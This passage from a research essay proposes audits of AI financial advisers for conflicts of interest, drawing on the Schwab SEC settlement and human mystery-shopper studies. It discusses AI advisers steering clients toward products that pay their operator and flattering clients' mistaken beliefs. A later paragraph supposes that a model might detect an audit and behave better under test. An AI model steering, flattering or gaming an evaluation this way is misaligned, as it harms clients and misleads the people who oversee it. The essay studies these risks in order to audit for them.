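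Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty, with the money going to harmed clients. They neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings. Charles Schwab stressed in its *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC Related to 2015-2018 Disclosures* (2022) that it had addressed the matter years earlier.

This was steering, because the cash went into clients' portfolios whatever they believed about investing. Schwab didn't need to persuade clients, because they had handed over the choice of investments and it could set the rules that built their portfolios to serve its own interest. An AI agent that manages money, rather than only giving advice, would offer its operator the same opportunity. A mystery shopper could have recorded how much cash the service held, but the evidence of what Schwab knew about the cost came from its internal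 analyses.

The SEC's case was about what Schwab told its clients. The order, as quoted in NYU Law's enforcement database, found "false and misleading statements" in the firms' regulatory filings. Six days earlier, a federal judge had dismissed a class action that accused the service of breaching its fiduciary duty by holding too much cash, as ThinkAdvisor (2022) reported. Schwab could therefore keep earning money from the cash as long as it disclosed this. Its 2022 disclosures stated that Charles Schwab earned income from the cash in clients' portfolios and that the cash lowered clients' returns under certain market conditions.

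## What does the human evidence predict for AI advisers, and how can it be tested?

The human audits suggest that an AI adviser whose operator earns money from certain funds will argue hardest against portfolios that earn the operator nothing, even if those portfolios are good. An AI adviser with nothing to sell will probably go along with users' mistakes whether or not anyone profits from them. Researchers could test both predictions by presenting chatbots with the same client profiles used in the Boston study. No published study seems to have done this, although it would be cheap and could separate causes that the Boston study couldn't.

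### Four predictions

| Prediction | Human evidence for it | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| If the operator earns money on active funds, the AI argues against index funds more often | Strong evidence that advisers do this (85% in Boston), less on why | It does so just as often when the operator earns nothing |
| With the same operator, the AI is gentlest with mistakes that pay | Weak: 19% of Boston advisers encouraged returns chasing and 10% encouraged holding employer stock | The payment makes it no gentler with returns chasing than with employer stock |
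| With no commercial interest, the AI agrees about equally with all stated beliefs | Weak: Indian agents went along with some beliefs, usually at little cost to themselves | Stating a belief changes nothing, or matters mainly for mistakes that sellers profit from |
| Users' satisfaction doesn't reveal bad advice | Fairly strong: most Australian clients who got poor advice thought it was good | Users' ratings fall when experts' ratings fall |

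The first prediction could hold while the second fails. Most Boston advisers criticised all three invested portfolios, perhaps because they wanted clients to move their whole accounts. A chatbot that promotes active funds might also criticise all three, the returns-chasing portfolio no less than the others.

If a chatbot with no known sponsor still criticized returns chasing more gently than other mistakes, it could have learned to do so from writing about investing, some of which is sales material. The result wouldn't prove that the chatbot had a hidden sponsor.

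Some evidence already supports the prediction about satisfaction. Takayanagi and colleagues found that users preferred an outgoing chatbot even though its advice seemed worse. In an experiment with 285 American adults, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) found that the style of the advice and the label on its source affected how people judged it. Those who judged the advice more favourably also trusted it more, and those who trusted it were more willing to rely on it.

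People can also like advice without acting on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what participants did when their choices had consequences for them. A direct test of the prediction would have users and experts rate the same conversations without knowing what the operator earned.

### Where the comparison with people may fail

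A model doesn't receive a commission, so a larger payment to its operator may not make the advice worse, as Maier and colleagues found with flights. Operators also earn money in ways that human advisers usually don't. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) lists in-house funds, payments for directing customers' trades, lending out securities and sharing revenue with affiliated companies. An operator that profits from lending out customers' shares may prefer that customers leave their portfolios alone, whereas a broker on commission wants them to trade.

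An operator can also tell a model to correct its users, which worked well when Ross and colleagues tried it. The results of an AI audit therefore apply to a model with particular instructions, which the operator can change overnight.

One AI company's mistakes can also reach millions of people. If a fifth of human advisers would answer a question wrongly, a client who asks two of them at random has a 4 percent chance of hearing the wrong answer from both. But if a chatbot answers the question wrongly, a client who asks it again will probably get the same mistake.

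Asking another company's chatbot may not help much either. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026) had GPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 choose one of three portfolios for each of 1,000 invented clients. GPT and Gemini made the same choice for 94 percent of the clients, and all three models agreed on 73 percent. But they sometimes differed sharply. With everything else equal, Claude recommended more risk for education savings than for retirement savings, while the other two recommended much less. Whichever approach is wrong, the mistake affects every parent who asks that model, though the company can also correct it for everyone at once.

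Finally, a model may detect that it is being tested. The Boston advisers met a person with a plausible life, whereas many AI tests list a client's age, income and risk tolerance in a fixed order. If a model gives more careful advice when a request looks like a test, the audit will understate the problem. Researchers could have a separate model try to distinguish the audit's conversations from real ones, and rewrite the scripts if it succeeds. Even if the separate model fails, the model being tested might still detect the audit.

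### The nearest existing test

*BiasMix-Finance* (Kukreja, Kukreja et al., 2026) tested how models respond to clients with biased preferences. It combined three levels of risk with eight biases, including a fear of missing out on energy shares, a fixation on technology, neglect of fees and a preference for American shares only. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 nano and Llama 3.3 70B each had to divide the client's money among 16 funds, within limits on volatility, fees and concentration.

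Across three ways of prompting the models, 67 percent of the first drafts broke at least one limit. Asking a model to criticise its own draft, or choosing the best of five drafts, tended to help. But every draft for the cautious clients broke a limit, whichever model and method produced it.

These results don't show that the models gave in to the clients' biases, because the researchers didn't test the same clients without the biases. The limits were also very strict. The concentration limit for cautious clients required at least nine funds. A portfolio with 60 percent in an S&P 500 index fund and 40 percent in a broad bond fund would have failed at all three risk levels, although many people would consider it sensible.

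Kukreja and colleagues then used a separate program to replace each failing draft with the nearest portfolio that met all the limits. This always worked in the final test. The median change amounted to moving about 5 percent of the money from one fund to another, although portfolios for cautious clients needed much larger changes. Even with such a program keeping the portfolio within set limits, a chatbot could still tell the client that chasing energy shares is a good idea.

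### A Boston audit for chatbots

A fuller test would combine the four Boston portfolios with three kinds of operator: one that earns nothing from the client's choice, one that earns money on active funds and one that earns money on index funds. In half the conversations, the client would state a belief. This makes 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 combinations. The last two columns of the table show the advice that would earn the operator the most.

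| Client's portfolio | Belief, when stated | Operator paid on active funds | Operator paid on index funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent winners, in active sector funds | "I want more industries that did well last year" | Keep them and buy more | Replace them with index funds |
| Employer stock | "My company is a great investment" | Replace it with active funds | Replace it with index funds |
| Index funds | "Low fees matter a lot to me" | Replace them with active funds | Keep them and buy more |
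| Cash | "Cash is the safest choice for the long run" | Buy active funds | Buy index funds |

The cash client's belief differs from the Boston audit, where clients with cash said they would accept more risk. The index client's belief is correct, which helps the audit detect a chatbot that contradicts everyone. Such a chatbot would look excellent if every client were mistaken.

The operator's payment must not affect the client's costs, because a difference in costs could change which fund is best for the client. The payment should also depend on how much money is in each type of fund rather than on new sales. If it depended on sales, even an operator paid on index funds would earn more when the client swapped one index fund for another.

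The wording of the instruction also affects what an audit measures. *The Point of No Return* (2026) gave a model the role of a self-interested adviser whose goal was to earn as much commission as possible, which mostly tests whether the model follows orders. An audit could first tell the model only what the operator earns on certain funds, then add an explicit request to favour those funds in a second version. *The Point of No Return* also measures whether the model recommends a product with the highest commission, the lowest expected return and the highest volatility. This measure is useful because nobody could defend that recommendation as a sincere preference for active management.

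After each conversation, coders who don't know what the operator earned would record how the chatbot responded to the client's belief. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* uses four categories: challenging the user, agreeing explicitly, agreeing implicitly and staying neutral. Implicit agreement includes building advice on the user's plan without questioning it. A chatbot might warn a client about chasing returns and then list last year's best-performing funds, so the coders should record the funds it recommends separately from what it says about the belief.

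The audit could also give human advisers the same written client descriptions, as Baeckström and Matkovskyy did. But advisers earn no commission from an imaginary client, so this kind of survey can't replace real visits.

### What reversing the payment reveals

In Boston, advisers who wanted a commission and advisers who sincerely preferred active funds would both have argued against index funds. An AI audit could separate these explanations by reversing the operator's payment, so that the operator earns more when clients choose index funds. The table shows how often three invented chatbots argue against the index portfolio.

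| Operator's payment | Favours whatever pays | Has learned to prefer active funds | Becomes more critical whenever payment comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| On active funds | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| On index funds | 20% | 70% | 50% |

Only the first chatbot is steering. A simpler audit that compared no payment with payment on active funds would wrongly suggest that the third is too.

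A real model may combine these patterns. Suppose it argues against the index portfolio in 40 percent of conversations with no payment, 70 percent with payment on active funds and 30 percent with payment on index funds. If the payment has an equally strong effect in both directions:

- effect of which funds pay = (70 − 30) ÷ 2 = 20 percentage points
- effect of mentioning any payment = (70 + 30) ÷ 2 − 40 = 10 percentage points

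The assumption could be wrong, since a model might more readily follow a payment that favours good advice. But the 40-point difference between the two payments doesn't depend on the assumption, and only the difference in which funds pay can cause it.

Researchers who audit human advisers don't control the advisers' pay, but with an AI model they can change one sentence in the instructions and leave everything else the same.

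### How many conversations would it take?

Suppose the researchers want to detect a gap as large as the one in Boston, where about 19 percent of advisers encouraged returns chasing and 10 percent encouraged holding employer stock. The usual formula for the number of conversations in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for ruling out luck, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size (its power). For 19 and 10 percent:

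n = 7.84 × (0.1539 + 0.09) ÷ 0.09² ≈ 236

All 24 combinations would therefore need about 5,700 conversations. The Boston study, with groups of 103 and 62 visits, had only about a 38 percent chance of detecting a gap this large. An audit with 236 conversations in each group could also refute a prediction, because a measured gap of zero would rule out a true gap of more than about 6 points.

To test whether the payment increases a chatbot's encouragement of returns chasing more than its encouragement of employer stock, researchers must compare four groups of conversations, with and without the payment for each mistake. If the chatbot encourages the client in 19 percent of conversations in one group and 10 percent in each of the other three, each group needs about 410 conversations. The 5,700 conversations are still enough if the researchers combine those with and without a stated belief, which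 gives 472 per group.

The researchers couldn't get a useful sample by running one script 236 times. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* asked about each client five times, and the models gave the same answer all five times for 83 to 92 percent of the clients. Between 92 and 97 percent of the variation in the recommendations came from differences between clients. When that share is ρ, m runs of one script provide as much information as

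m ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent conversations. With ρ at 0.92, five runs are worth about 1.07 conversations, and 236 runs are worth about 1.09. The true loss would probably be smaller here, because the 1,000 clients differed much more than clients with the same Boston portfolio would, which makes ρ larger. But a repeated script mainly measures how the model responds to that script.

It would be better to write 236 client stories, with different ages, amounts, funds and ways of speaking, and use each story once in all 24 combinations, so that the same client appears with and without the payment. This would also avoid a weakness of the Boston study, where each auditor played only one kind of client. The stories should draw on real people's language. Choukhmane and colleagues estimate that users would be about 5 percent richer at age 60 if they followed the advice given in response to requests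 from people with high financial literacy rather than to requests from other people.

Even 5,700 varied conversations with one model would amount to repeated meetings with one adviser. In the Boston study, auditors visited many advisers, so the results are evidence about the local market. To support conclusions about chatbots in general, an AI audit would have to test several companies' models and repeat the test when those models changed.

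### Changing one answer

*Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) shows how to measure the effect of a single survey answer on a model's advice. The researchers used a survey that had asked the same Americans in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take, on a four-level scale. In 2009, 41 percent changed their answer. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current models and asked how much of their money the households should put in shares. They then changed only the risk answer and asked again.

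When the answer changed, the recommended share moved by an average of 24 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. Across all households, including those whose answer stayed the same, it moved by 10 to 16 points. When the researchers repeated an identical request, it moved by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. A Boston-style audit also needs to repeat identical requests. Otherwise, researchers could mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the client's belief.

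Some of this response is appropriate, because people's attitudes do change. Bakshi and colleagues estimate how much of a difference in answers an adviser should believe as

λ = (ρ − R²) ÷ (1 − R²)

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's two answers, and R² is the share of the variation in answers that other facts about the person predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, λ is about 0.33. If someone's age, income and wealth predict level 2 and they answer level 3, the best estimate of their attitude is about 2.33. By this standard, the models responded 2.4 to 3.3 times too strongly. But the calculation treats every change between the two surveys as noise, even though the 2008 crisis probably changed some people's attitudes.

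When told that the answers were unreliable, the models recommended 22 percent in shares, instead of 4 percent, to clients who had said they would take no financial risk. This is a serious side effect, so an audit should distinguish between correcting a mistaken belief and overriding a preference.

Asking the client worked much better. In a separate test, moving the answer by one level changed the recommended share by an average of 33.5 points. When the adviser asked about the change and the client said it was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client confirmed the change, the models' recommendations fully reflected it. The client's replies were scripted and unusually clear, but the results show that an audit limited to one message can miss mistakes that an adviser would correct by asking.

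The main audit and its checks took 47,264 requests and cost about $98 in fees. At that price, 5,700 requests would cost about $12. Full conversations would cost more, and the largest expense would probably be paying people to check how the conversations were coded.

### Testing the app that people use

Researchers can control an operator's instructions through a model's programming interface (API), which developers use to build their own services. But most people use an app, where the model, search tools and hidden instructions may differ.

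Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, compared answers from the ChatGPT and Gemini websites with answers from the companies' APIs. They submitted 117 real questions from people asking what to buy, each three times, to the websites without logging in. They sent the same question to the company's API a fraction of a second after each answer arrived. They also ran the questions through Google Search.

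On average, ChatGPT's website and API shared only 12 percent of their source websites, and Gemini's shared 15 percent. But when the researchers repeated a question on the ChatGPT website, the two answers shared only 26 percent of their sources, so ordinary variation between answers explains part of the mismatch. These figures compare the sources the chatbots displayed, not the products they recommended.

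The recommended products often changed too. Two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about 18 percent of their products, although this figure is somewhat too low because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. These recommendations were much less consistent than the choices among three fixed portfolios in *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor*. A financial audit might find that a chatbot always recommends active funds but keeps changing which ones.

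When the chatbots recommended products, they also asked the user a question 82 to 97 percent of the time. Auditors would therefore need prepared replies, as the Boston actors did.

An audit could use the API to test whether the operator's payment changes the advice, then ask a smaller set of questions in the app to see what users are told. The app's results alone couldn't show whether the company's real commercial interests changed the advice, because researchers can't switch those interests on and off. New European rules may help. In August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers access to some data.

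### Following the client for years

The human audits recorded only a first meeting. In *SHIJIANBENCH* (2026), Gong, Jiang and colleagues followed 27 kinds of simulated investor through the Chinese fund market from February 2021 to January 2026. They ran each investor through the same market history without an adviser and with each of several advisers. The table shows some of the scores (higher is better). Advice quality covers accuracy and fit with the client, and investor outcomes cover returns and risk control.

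| Adviser | Advice quality | Investor outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 | 81.0 | 64.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 68.2 | 64.1 |
| Fixed rules using the client's details | 56.3 | 64.9 |
| Neutral information only | 15.4 | 61.0 |

An AI judge rated the three models' advice much higher than the fixed rules' advice, but the investors did no better with it. If this holds for real people, an audit that grades only conversations could overestimate how much a good adviser helps.

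The same method could show whether a chatbot that at first agrees with a client who chases returns later corrects them, or keeps encouraging them after the fashionable funds fall. Researchers would need to report the client's results separately from the operator's, because the benchmark's overall score also credits business value, so an adviser could offset worse client outcomes by bringing in more business.

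The main weakness is the simulated investors. Gong and colleagues adjusted them to match 7,199 real users in how much risk they took and how they traded as the market moved. Neither measure shows how people respond to advice, which is what the comparison between advisers depends on. In the German brokerage experiment, real customers hardly followed the advice they had accepted.
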